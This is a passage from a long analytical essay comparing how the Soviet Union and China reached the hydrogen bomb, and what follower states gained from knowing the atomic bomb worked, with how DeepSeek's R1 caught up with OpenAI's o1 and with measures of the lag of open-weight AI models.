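Soviet physicists had the two-stage idea on paper only 14 months after Mike, which is surprising if the idea was as much of a fluke as Bethe believed. Hirsch and Mathews proposed that the Soviets had learned it from the test itself. A bomb exploded in the open air scatters radioactive debris around the world, and its make-up holds clues to how the bomb worked. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that competent physicists could have discovered from Mike's debris that the fuel had been compressed. He also thought they would then have needed about three years to build a bomb, but he admitted that he could not prove any of this.

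The theory was reasonable, since American scientists had learned a good deal from the debris of the Soviet tests in 1949 and 1953. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, had urged the Secretary of State to postpone Mike, partly because he was sure the test would help Soviet scientists. Britain may have benefited in this way too. According to Bethe, British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had shared with them.

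Carson Mark, Bethe's successor as head of theory at Los Alamos, doubted that anyone could have deduced the design from the debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 1991) objects more specifically that the clues Hirsch and Mathews relied on would not have been enough without a further one.

A Soviet physics journal translated the Hirsch and Mathews article in 1991 in the hope that the country's weapon designers would respond. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) replied in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, after some official restrictions were lifted. Khariton had been scientific head of the weapons laboratory from 1946 to 1992, so few people could have known more about the subject. He also had an obvious interest in defending his colleagues' originality, and he and Smirnov had already rejected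 Western claims about the hydrogen bomb in their 1993 lecture.

The declassified Soviet report *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) is better evidence than anyone's testimony. It describes the first comprehensive Soviet study of debris from American tests. The study took place between March and June 1954, at least a month after the two-stage memo. Aircraft carrying filters flew 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China, and the debris was far less concentrated than expected.

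Soviet scientists had caught some of Mike's debris in March 1953, but Kurchatov and colleagues mention it only as a guide to how much radioactivity to expect in 1954. They judged that the American bombs tested in 1954, which were two-stage weapons, resembled the layer cake of August 1953. Kurchatov approved this report more than a year after Zeldovich and Sakharov had written their memo. If his laboratory could not recognise a two-stage bomb from debris a few weeks old, it is unlikely to have discovered the principle from Mike's debris, which was four months old.

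Soviet scientists eventually learned more from American fallout. In *Regarding the Nature of the fallout path of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Emanuel worked out the general type of one of the 1954 bombs. But he used sources from 1955, so his work came too late to have inspired the memo.

Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, whose book also claims that Fuchs briefed the Chinese, suggest instead that a spy at Los Alamos gave Moscow the idea. Historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Wellerstein and Geist raise two good objections. Even after building their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether the American ones worked the same way. And if Sakharov's great invention had been stolen, the security services would have had every reason to announce it when he became the country's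 most famous dissident.

Soviet physicists therefore most likely found the two-stage principle themselves, which suggests that Teller judged the difficulty of finding it more accurately than Bethe did.

### China's two dead ends

Bethe also could not explain how China had developed the hydrogen bomb so quickly. Zhang has since pieced together an answer from Chinese memoirs, biographies and official histories.

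Liu Jie, the minister in charge of China's nuclear industry, asked the head of the visiting Soviet experts how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic bomb and did not get a satisfactory answer. He concluded that the Soviet Union would not share this technology and that China should start on the theory before it had an atomic bomb. In December 1960 Peng Huanwu set up a small theory group at the Institute of Atomic Energy, away from the weapons laboratory so that it would not distract the bomb designers. Yu Min, who would make the main discovery, joined a month later. The group grew to nearly 40 people.

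The weapons laboratory began hydrogen bomb research in 1963, once it had a theoretical design for the atomic bomb. It started with the Soviet layer cake design. Zhang does not know how the Chinese obtained it, though the 1957 agreement had promised them a bomb of that kind. Some of the data were missing. Peng, who now led the work, spent about a year on the design with his team before deciding that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb.

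Researchers at the laboratory also looked for clues in public sources. Zhou Guangzhao brought a pile of magazines to a workshop and pointed out that nuclear missiles in the photographs were long and thin, while the layer cake was a large sphere. The researchers got special permission to borrow foreign newspapers from the Beijing library, including every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945, and reportedly took them away in jeeps. They read them all and found one relevant sentence, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a brilliant idea of Teller's but did not explain the idea.

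In November 1964 Liu Jie estimated that a hydrogen bomb would take three to five years. Zhou Enlai told him that five years was too long, and Mao thought even three was too slow. In February 1965 the ministry set a target of 1968, which would make China the fastest country to move from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb.

By then the two groups had merged, and they spent the first half of 1965 on approaches that failed. One was similar to the American Super, and simulations showed it would always lose more energy than it produced. Zhang mentions that this idea could have come from Fuchs, if he really met Qian Sanqiang in 1959. In that case Fuchs would have misled both the Soviet Union and China with the same mistake. The other approach was the layer cake again, despite Peng's earlier conclusion. In July the leaders of the laboratory settled for building a very large layer cake first and a proper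 hydrogen bomb later.

### A hundred days in Shanghai

In late September 1965 Yu and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to run simulations on a computer. Their task was to improve the large layer cake, but Yu was more interested in why so little of its fusion fuel burned. He worked through the problem in a series of lectures for the younger scientists, and found that the bomb would blow itself apart before the fuel could burn properly.

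One day a programmer, Liu Yuqin, simulated a bomb with a yield of three million tons of TNT, causing great excitement in the computer room. She had accidentally entered 20 times too much fuel. The bomb was impossible, but the mistake showed the group that fuel at very high density would burn well. Yu reasoned that ordinary explosives could never compress it enough and that the energy would have to come from the fission bomb. Calculations on 1 and 2 November confirmed that this could work.

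In December the ministry made Yu's design its main plan and kept the layer cake as a backup. Yu later said that this quick decision saved the project, because the Cultural Revolution began a few months afterwards.

China tested a layer-cake bomb on 9 May 1966, mainly to check its calculations about fusion fuel. On 28 December it tested a two-stage bomb at deliberately low power, equal to 122,000 tons of TNT. On 17 June 1967 an aircraft dropped the full-power version, which released the equivalent of 3.3 million tons. China's leaders had planned this test for October but brought it forward after hearing that France might test a hydrogen bomb that year.

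Zhang describes all this as an achievement without foreign help. That seems fair for the central idea, although the evidence comes largely from the participants. It is less true of the bomb as a whole, because Soviet experts had helped design the plant that made the fusion fuel and the one at Lanzhou that enriched the uranium.

### From fission to fusion in five countries

The table shows how long each of the first five nuclear powers took to go from its first fission test to its first test of a two-stage bomb with a yield of at least one megaton.

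| Country | First fission test | First large two-stage test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 88 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 75 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 61 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 102 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 32 months |

China took by far the least time to get from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb, and its interval would be only 26 months if it ended with the low-power test of December 1966. The Soviet interval would fall to just under four years if the layer cake of 1953 counted as a hydrogen bomb.

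These intervals exaggerate China's speed, because its theorists had started work nearly four years before its first atomic test. China took six and a half years to get from the founding of Peng's group to the full-power test, while the Soviet Union took about seven and a half years from the expansion of its programme in June 1948. France was the slowest, even though four other countries had already shown that such a bomb was possible. Bethe blamed this partly on France's poor collection of debris, but nothing in Zhang's account suggests that China relied on debris either.

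The time from idea to test varied much less. The United States took about 20 months from Teller and Ulam's report of March 1951 to the Mike test. The Soviet Union took 22 months from the memo of January 1954, and China took a little over 19 from Yu's calculations. In these three countries, delays in finding the idea therefore delayed the hydrogen bomb, whereas the wait for the first atomic bombs had mostly been for fissile material.

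A stolen design could have shortened China's search for the two-stage principle. If China had known the principle on the day of its first atomic test and then worked at the same pace, it would have had a full-power hydrogen bomb around the end of May 1966, about a year earlier than it did. That gain is real but modest, given that the principle was the most closely guarded idea in the American weapons programme.

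It was modest partly because China already had nearly everything else. China and the Soviet Union each had fissile material, a weapons laboratory, a test site and a team that had recently built an atomic bomb, which is a necessary part of a hydrogen bomb. When Peng's group began its work in 1960, China had no highly enriched uranium, so even a complete American design would not have enabled it to build a hydrogen bomb.

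## What followers gained from knowing the bomb worked

Every country that built an atomic bomb after August 1945 knew from the start that it was possible. The Americans did not know this when they began, yet no later programme was as quick as theirs. Either the knowledge was worth little, or other obstacles slowed the followers enough to hide its value.

The table compares the first five programmes. Programme time runs from the decision to build a bomb to the first test, and catch-up time runs from the first American test. The last column is a judgement, and the entry for France is the least certain.

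| Country | Decision | First test | Programme time | Catch-up time | Foreign help | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1942 | July 1945 | 3 years 6 months | – | British and Canadian partners, refugee scientists | Fissile material |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | 4 years 1 month | Stolen designs, German specialists and uranium | Uranium, then plutonium |
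| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months | 7 years 3 months | Wartime work at Los Alamos | Money, staff and plant |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years 2 months | 14 years 7 months | Little | Political backing |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months | 19 years 3 months | Soviet machines, training and lectures | Enriched uranium |

The measured length of a bomb programme depends heavily on what counts as the decision to start it. The political scientists Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, count from when a country's top leader first authorised a weapons programme. They date the Soviet programme from February 1943, when it was a small laboratory, and the British one from October 1941, which gives six and a half years for the Soviet Union and eleven for Britain. Hymans, in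 *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, starts the same programmes in 1945 and 1946 and gets four years and six. Both choices are defensible, because Britain did have a bomb programme in 1941 but merged most of that work into the Manhattan Project and had to restart after the war.

The American figure can change just as much with the choice of starting date. Roosevelt approved government research on uranium in October 1939, and counting from then, the United States took five years and nine months, longer than France. But France had also done years of research before its decision. A follower looks faster than the United States only if one counts early research for the United States but not for the follower.

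The American government took more than two years to get from that first research to a decision to build a bomb, largely because nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. A demonstration that the bomb works should help followers most at this stage. Programme time is counted only from the decision, so it leaves out much of the time a follower could save.

### What Hiroshima told other governments

Thorfin Hogness, who had directed the chemists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, wrote in late 1945 that the greatest secret of the bomb, that it worked, was already out. In the article, which the University of Chicago Magazine has republished, he argued that other countries would now be short of industry and technical skill, not science. He thought the United States could give them all its basic science and might still not speed up their first bomb by a single day.

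The explosion showed only that a bomb was possible. Other governments learned roughly what it had cost because the Americans told them. On the day of the bombing, Secretary of War Henry Stimson named the project's main sites and scientists (*Stimson Press Release*, 1945). Reports of the $2 billion budget followed, as did the Smyth Report's outline of the work. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the peak workforce at about 130,000 and compares the plant and payroll to those of the American car industry.

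Before August 1945, a government that spent $2 billion on a bomb ran a serious risk of failing to build one. Afterwards, a large country could be confident that enough money and effort would produce a weapon, although it still had to decide whether it could afford one. For a small country, the cost was discouraging.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, compared learning that the bomb worked to learning that a coded message is not gibberish, which he considered the most useful thing a codebreaker can know. He argued that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent" of the way to finding it. He expected that, with this assurance, scientists anywhere in the world would need only a few years to build a bomb.

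The fifty per cent was a figure of speech, and the prediction was too bold. China took nearly ten years from its decision, and most countries never tried. Wiener was thinking about how scientists solve problems, but most of the work of building a bomb was mining, construction and running plants. Hogness was the better guide to that work, and if he was right, the demonstration mattered mainly because it gave governments a reason to pay for the plants.

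Hogness recalled that some scientists on the Manhattan Project proposed not exploding a bomb, even as an experiment, so that other countries would assume the project had failed and not start their own. Opponents replied that the secret would get out, that somebody would have to account for the $2 billion, and that Congress would not pay for further research without public support. They also feared that more American soldiers would die. The plan would have been especially weak against the Soviet Union, whose spies could have reported that the Americans had a bomb ready and expected it to work.

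### Germany without a demonstration

Wartime Germany was a capable country, but it had no demonstration that a bomb would work, and it gave up on building one. Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, worked on the German uranium project. In June 1942 the researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. German History in Documents and Images describes the project as scrapped at that point, though research on a reactor continued.

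In August 1945, Heisenberg and nine other German scientists were prisoners at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British secretly recorded their conversations. The American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall Transcripts* include their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist, said they had all been convinced that nobody could finish a bomb during the war.

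A demonstration of the bomb would have shown Heisenberg that 120,000 workers could produce one, but not that Germany could do it before the war ended.

The news from Hiroshima seems to have helped Heisenberg work out the physics of the bomb. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, found no theory of a bomb in the report he wrote for the German army in 1939 and 1940. He presented one to his fellow prisoners on 14 August 1945, eight days after Hiroshima. Meyer and Schwarz think he could easily have worked it out in 1940 from material already in his report. If so, the demonstration gave him a reason to do the calculation rather than any physics he lacked.

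The Farm Hall conversations need to be read with caution because the prisoners were explaining their own failure. According to Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics*, they had believed themselves far ahead of the Allies and invented a self-serving story about why they had no bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who investigated the German project for the Americans, thought they had misunderstood the physics, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*. If Goudsmit was right, a demonstration that the bomb worked would have helped Germany even more, because its physicists would have learned that they had made a mistake.

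Germany had other reasons to give up. Heisenberg wrote after the war, in a report quoted by Europhysics News (2007), that the country's leaders expected an early end to the fighting and forbade large projects that did not promise quick returns. Kurt Diebner made the same complaint while imprisoned with him at Farm Hall. Labour and raw materials were scarce, and Heisenberg said the state had little trust in its scientists. Even proof that a bomb was possible might not have persuaded the government to spend several years on one.

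The United States had no demonstration either. The MAUD report's estimate of two or three years was similar to what the Germans told Speer, but Churchill and Roosevelt went ahead. American factories were out of reach of enemy bombers, and the Allies feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Wellerstein, in *Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that this fear launched the American programme, and that the Allies discovered only by the end of 1944 how little Germany had done. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a government to pursue a weapon before anyone has shown that it works.

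### Why no follower was faster

The benefit of knowing the bomb worked, like the benefit of espionage, is how much sooner a country built its own bomb than it would have without that help. A country that took eight years but would otherwise have taken twelve gained four years, even though it was slower than the United States. Gordin's observation that no country has beaten the Manhattan Project's three and a half years is therefore not strong evidence that the demonstration helped little.

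The United States built the bomb first partly because it had the world's largest economy, undamaged by the war, and the help of British scientists and refugees from across Europe. Stalin's project began in a devastated country, and Mao's in a very poor one. The Americans also hindered later programs by buying up nearly all the known uranium.

The Americans had also avoided delays from uncertainty by developing several ways of producing fissile material at once. This was extremely expensive, but faster than trying one method after another. A follower who knew which methods worked could build fewer plants, which would save a lot of money but not necessarily produce a bomb any sooner. To learn which methods worked, however, a follower needed the Smyth Report or a spy as well as the news from Hiroshima.

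Later programmes cast doubt on the idea that knowledge was the main obstacle. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 countries that definitely committed to building a bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about 17 years on average. The later countries knew the bomb worked and had far more published science than the earlier ones, so a lack of public knowledge cannot explain why they did worse.

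Hymans blames bad management for the failure of many later nuclear programmes. He argues that the early ones succeeded because scientists and engineers controlled their own work, whereas political leaders interfered in the later failures. He rejects poverty as an explanation. The countries that succeeded were poorer on average when they started, with an income of $3,773 per person in 1990 prices, compared with $5,520 for those that failed.

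These figures count against the idea that the followers were slow because they were poor, but income per person is a bad measure of what a government can spend on a bomb. The Soviet Union and China were poor but enormous, and their leaders could put vast numbers of people to work on the project whatever it did to living standards. Hymans also warns that every list of past nuclear programmes is unreliable, because governments kept so much about them secret.

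### Britain, France and Pakistan

Britain had much more to work with than the knowledge that the bomb worked. William Penney, who directed its first test, had worked on the first atomic bomb in America (History Today, *First British Atomic Bomb Test*). According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the British team at Los Alamos became the core of the country's post-war bomb project. These people had tacit knowledge that the Soviet Union could not have gained from stolen papers. Even so, Britain took 21 months longer than the Soviet Union to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one.

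British scientists had worked on the bomb, but the Americans had not let them into the plants that made plutonium. Cooperation broke down after the war, and Britain had to build its own plants with limited resources.

France had far less help. Norris (1994), in *British, French, and Chinese Nuclear Forces*, notes that no French scientists worked at Los Alamos, although France learned a limited amount about how the Americans had produced their materials. He calls France probably the most independent of the three countries and says that it therefore took longer to reach each milestone. Counting from 1945, France did take longer than Britain to reach its first test. But France decided to build a bomb almost eight years after Britain did, and it then took seven months less to get from that decision to a test.

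That comparison overstates France's achievement. Norris explains that the French bomb did not result from one clear decision. A small group of officials and scientists had worked towards it for years without clear authority, and the programme sped up markedly after Charles de Gaulle came to power in 1958. By the 1950s France could also draw on nearly a decade more of published science than Britain had in 1947. France is still the closest of the five countries to a case of demonstration without secrets. An industrial country with good physicists could evidently build a bomb with little outside help on the weapon.

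The secrets Pakistan stole covered how to enrich uranium to make fissile material, not just how to design a weapon. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for the European enrichment company URENCO and stole designs for its centrifuges, machines that separate uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Pakistan had begun its programme in 1972. Jo and Gartzke treat it as a nuclear power from 1987, when Khan strongly hinted that it had a bomb, while Hymans counts 18 years, to 1990. Even with the centrifuge designs and the bomb blueprints that China reportedly supplied, Pakistan did not succeed quickly.

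Khan later sold similar technology to Libya. According to Hymans, Libya bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant in 1997 and received blueprints for a bomb. It made almost no progress and gave up in 2003, when inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Libya had at least as much outside help as Pakistan, but not enough people who could use it. Still, Pakistan's own industry was weak, and without Khan's theft the country might have taken much longer to build a bomb, or failed.

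### What two cases cannot separate

China is an imperfect test of the demonstration effect because it did not work alone. Soviet specialists trained its scientists, explained a bomb design and built most of the Lanzhou enrichment plant. Norris adds that the Soviet Union apparently supplied blueprints for all the main types of plant that a bomb requires. Even earlier, in 1951, Irène Joliot-Curie gave a Chinese radiochemist radium to support the country's nuclear research, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Soviet withdrawal in 1960 prevented China from receiving more secrets, but Chinese scientists kept the knowledge they had already gained.

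Luck may also have shortened China's programme. Hymans argues that if Nie Rongzhen had been merely a competent manager, China would not have had a bomb before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, and would probably have had to wait until it ended a decade later. This seems too pessimistic, since China tested a full hydrogen bomb during the Cultural Revolution. But even a delay of two or three years would have made China look like a much less successful follower, although it would have had the same secrets and the same proof that a bomb could work.

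China took five years and nine months longer than the Soviet Union to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one. Poverty, famine and the loss of Soviet help slowed China's work, while Stalin's project had a detailed stolen design and first claim on resources from across the economy. Any of these differences might explain much of the gap, but two programmes are too few to show how much each contributed.

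Adding more countries helps only a little. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts about 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons, and notes that scholars disagree about some of the dates. Every country that launched a programme after 1945 already knew the bomb worked, so comparing those programmes with one another cannot show how much that knowledge helped.

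The programmes that lacked proof that a bomb would work all belonged to the Second World War. Jo and Gartzke list American, British, Soviet, German and Japanese ones, and only the American programme produced a bomb before the war ended. Either a demonstration or peacetime might have helped the other four, and comparing wartime programmes with later ones cannot separate the two effects.

A sudden change within a single country is more informative, because its wealth and scientific talent barely change in a few months. In May 1945, the Soviet project was still only a small laboratory, even though Germany had been defeated and Moscow already had excellent intelligence from stolen papers. Stalin made the project the country's first priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

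Hiroshima probably changed Stalin's mind, but it showed him both that a bomb worked and that the United States had one and would use it. A government that had never doubted the physics might still have started a crash programme because of the threat. The Soviet decision is therefore good evidence that a public success can lead a rival to commit fully, but it does not show how much of that commitment came from learning that the bomb was possible.

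## AI reasoning models and catching up after a public demonstration

On 12 September 2024 the American company OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, but withheld most of the method. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar scores. It also published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained them. Much like China before its hydrogen bomb, DeepSeek already had almost everything except the new step.

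### What OpenAI revealed

Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. OpenAI trained o1 to do this better and tested it on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the earlier model GPT-4o solved 9 per cent of the 2024 problems and o1 solved 74 per cent. o1-preview, the version people could use when the results were published, solved 45 per cent.

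OpenAI also gave a rough outline of the method. It had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Scores kept rising as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model spent longer on each problem. The company even published several examples of o1-preview's reasoning.

OpenAI did not explain how it had rewarded the model or which problems it had used. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the rest, including "competitive advantage" and wanting to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. In effect, competitors learned that such a model was possible, as Hiroshima had shown for the bomb, and on the same day got a very short equivalent of the Smyth Report, the public account of how the bomb was made.

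### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. From it they trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

1. Choose a problem in mathematics, programming, science or logic that has a checkable answer.
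2. Have the model write 16 responses, each with its reasoning first and its answer last.
3. Have a program score each response, mainly on whether the answer is correct.
4. Adjust the weights to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The fourth step needs a way to decide what counts as better. DeepSeek compared each response with the other 15 to the same problem:

*advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores*

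If four of the 16 responses are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct responses more likely, but limits how much the model can change in one step. If all 16 are wrong, they all score 0 and the model has no correct response to learn from.

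The base model therefore has to be good enough to succeed sometimes. DeepSeek first tried this method on two small models, which began repeating themselves and barely improved. The method worked on three larger ones.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of training, with 32 problems in each. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Nobody had given it examples of good reasoning to imitate, but its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

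R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another of its models rewrite them more clearly, and trained V3-Base on them. It then ran more reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it used the improved model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. It trained the model on these, then ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless responses. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems, only slightly more than R1-Zero, so nearly all the gain in mathematics had come from the simpler procedure used to train R1-Zero.

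### How close R1 came

The table compares R1 with GPT-4o and the 17 December 2024 version of o1. Guo and colleagues took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to use from mainland China.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (% solved) | 9.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics (% solved) | 13 | 80 | 75 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 49.9 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
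| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 759 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software (% fixed) | 38.8 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider, code editing (%) | 16.0 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (%) | 38.2 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

The 2025 exam is the better test of mathematics because it took place after DeepSeek had trained R1. Solutions to the 2024 problems could have been among the web pages V3-Base was trained on, although DeepSeek tried to filter them out. R1 was slightly behind o1 on the 2025 problems and well behind on obscure facts, which reinforcement learning on mathematics is unlikely to teach.

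R1 came out 34 days after the version of o1 in the table and 130 days after OpenAI reported most of that model's ability in September. The 130 days are the better measure of catch-up time because DeepSeek could start responding after the September report, though OpenAI had o1 working for some unknown period before then.

### Training data and cost

Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025, with new details about cost and data. The reasoning training cost $294,000, based on an assumed chip rental price of $2 an hour. This figure covers data preparation and the final training of R1-Zero and R1. The base model cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Neither figure measures the cost of setting up a company able to do this work, including its staff, chips and failed experiments.

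The final training runs took about 278 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 of the 130 days. DeepSeek must have spent most of the interval on other things, and the base model, V3-Base, was probably on the critical path. Its training text ran up to July 2024, and DeepSeek released the finished V3 in December. Even with a full description of OpenAI's method, DeepSeek could not have produced R1 before V3-Base was ready. It might have produced a weaker reasoning model sooner, since the method also worked on an older DeepSeek model.

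A description of OpenAI's method could also have spared DeepSeek some failed experiments. Its researchers tried rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was right. They also tried a search technique that had worked for the board game Go, but found that there were far too many possible ways to continue a text. OpenAI's announcement had not ruled out either approach.

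The new version of the paper also addressed a suspicion among OpenAI researchers that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web pages containing many answers written by those models, but said it had not included the answers deliberately.

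### What DeepSeek had besides the demonstration

V3-Base cannot have learned much about o1 from those web pages, because DeepSeek stopped collecting them about two months before OpenAI announced o1. It could have picked up some of the abilities of earlier OpenAI models from them. DeepSeek could still have used o1's answers in the later stages of training, and it did not publish the data that would settle this. But OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek had little of it to copy.

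Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment that makes copying less necessary to explain R1's performance. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1's reasoning could have reached its training data. The resulting model solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for the standard version. This is far below R1's score, but it shows that the method can improve reasoning without examples from o1. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 also suggested that the method was good enough without such examples.

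Published research was important. The formula for comparing responses is part of GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek's own researchers had published earlier in 2024. GRPO simplified an algorithm from 2017, and DeepSeek could also read years of work on chains of thought and on rewarding models for correct answers. DeepSeek was therefore already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning before OpenAI announced o1.

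This makes the value of the demonstration hard to judge. The paper doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek ran the Qwen experiment before o1's launch or only chose a model that predated it. The second is more likely, since the stated aim was to use a model that had not seen any such reasoning. If DeepSeek did run the experiment before the launch, it was already on the way to R1, the announcement mainly gave it confidence, and it might have built R1 only a little later without o1. Either way, DeepSeek learned from OpenAI that the approach would keep improving with more compute, which a small experiment could not have shown.

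DeepSeek also had experienced people. A Hoover Institution study of the people who wrote its papers identified a key team of 31, nearly all in research and engineering. Junxiao Song, who had proposed GRPO, was a core contributor to R1. Unlike Chinese physicists in 1955, the company did not have to build up tacit knowledge from nothing.

*How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that the company also had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips when it started out, which it later used for experiments with smaller models. It trained R1 on H800 chips, which American companies could sell to China until the United States banned the sales in 2023. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the controls on advanced chips. Its engineers responded by making training more efficient, mostly through a combination of known techniques.

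The failure of the small models shows that the method was not enough without a strong base model, which required the chips and the engineers. No similar experiment can show whether DeepSeek would have succeeded without the demonstration or the published research, because it had both throughout. At most, one can say that DeepSeek probably did not need OpenAI's secret method, because it found one that worked about as well and had already done most of the hard part of the work for other reasons.

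### Publication as a channel of catch-up

DeepSeek then published its own method. Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the paper's referees, told Science News that the company "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). Anyone could download the weights, and people had done so 10.9 million times by September 2025. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models that year.

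The paper was more helpful to followers than the Smyth Report had been, because Guo and colleagues gave their training settings and described their failures. A laboratory that started in February 2025 with a suitable base model could skip experiments that DeepSeek had needed to run. American companies, which were ahead, could use the paper too.

### How to measure a lag in months

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were between two and seven months behind the best American ones on most measures. These estimates usually compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so the comparison is a fair guide to the gap between the countries. The comparison would overstate the gap if a Chinese company had a better model that it hadn't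 released.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the simplest method. He takes the day a model's weights became public and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score:

*lag = release date of the open-weight model − date a closed model first reached its score*

The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index allows comparisons between models from different years. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By the same method, R1's lag was 130 days, which is exactly the time between the release of o1-preview and its own.

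The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December it was 93 days, though Kimi K3.1 Pro had not changed. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it, K3 would have been more than six months behind on the day before K3.1 Pro replaced it. A developer can therefore look two months or six months behind depending on when someone measures the lag.

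Averages avoid this problem. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
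|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, a month later | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average across many tests since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity only | Best open-weight model, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

### Why the measures disagree

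The lag depends on which skill is measured. The longer lag in the last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests. A model can be close to the frontier in mathematics and much further behind in a skill its developer worked on less.

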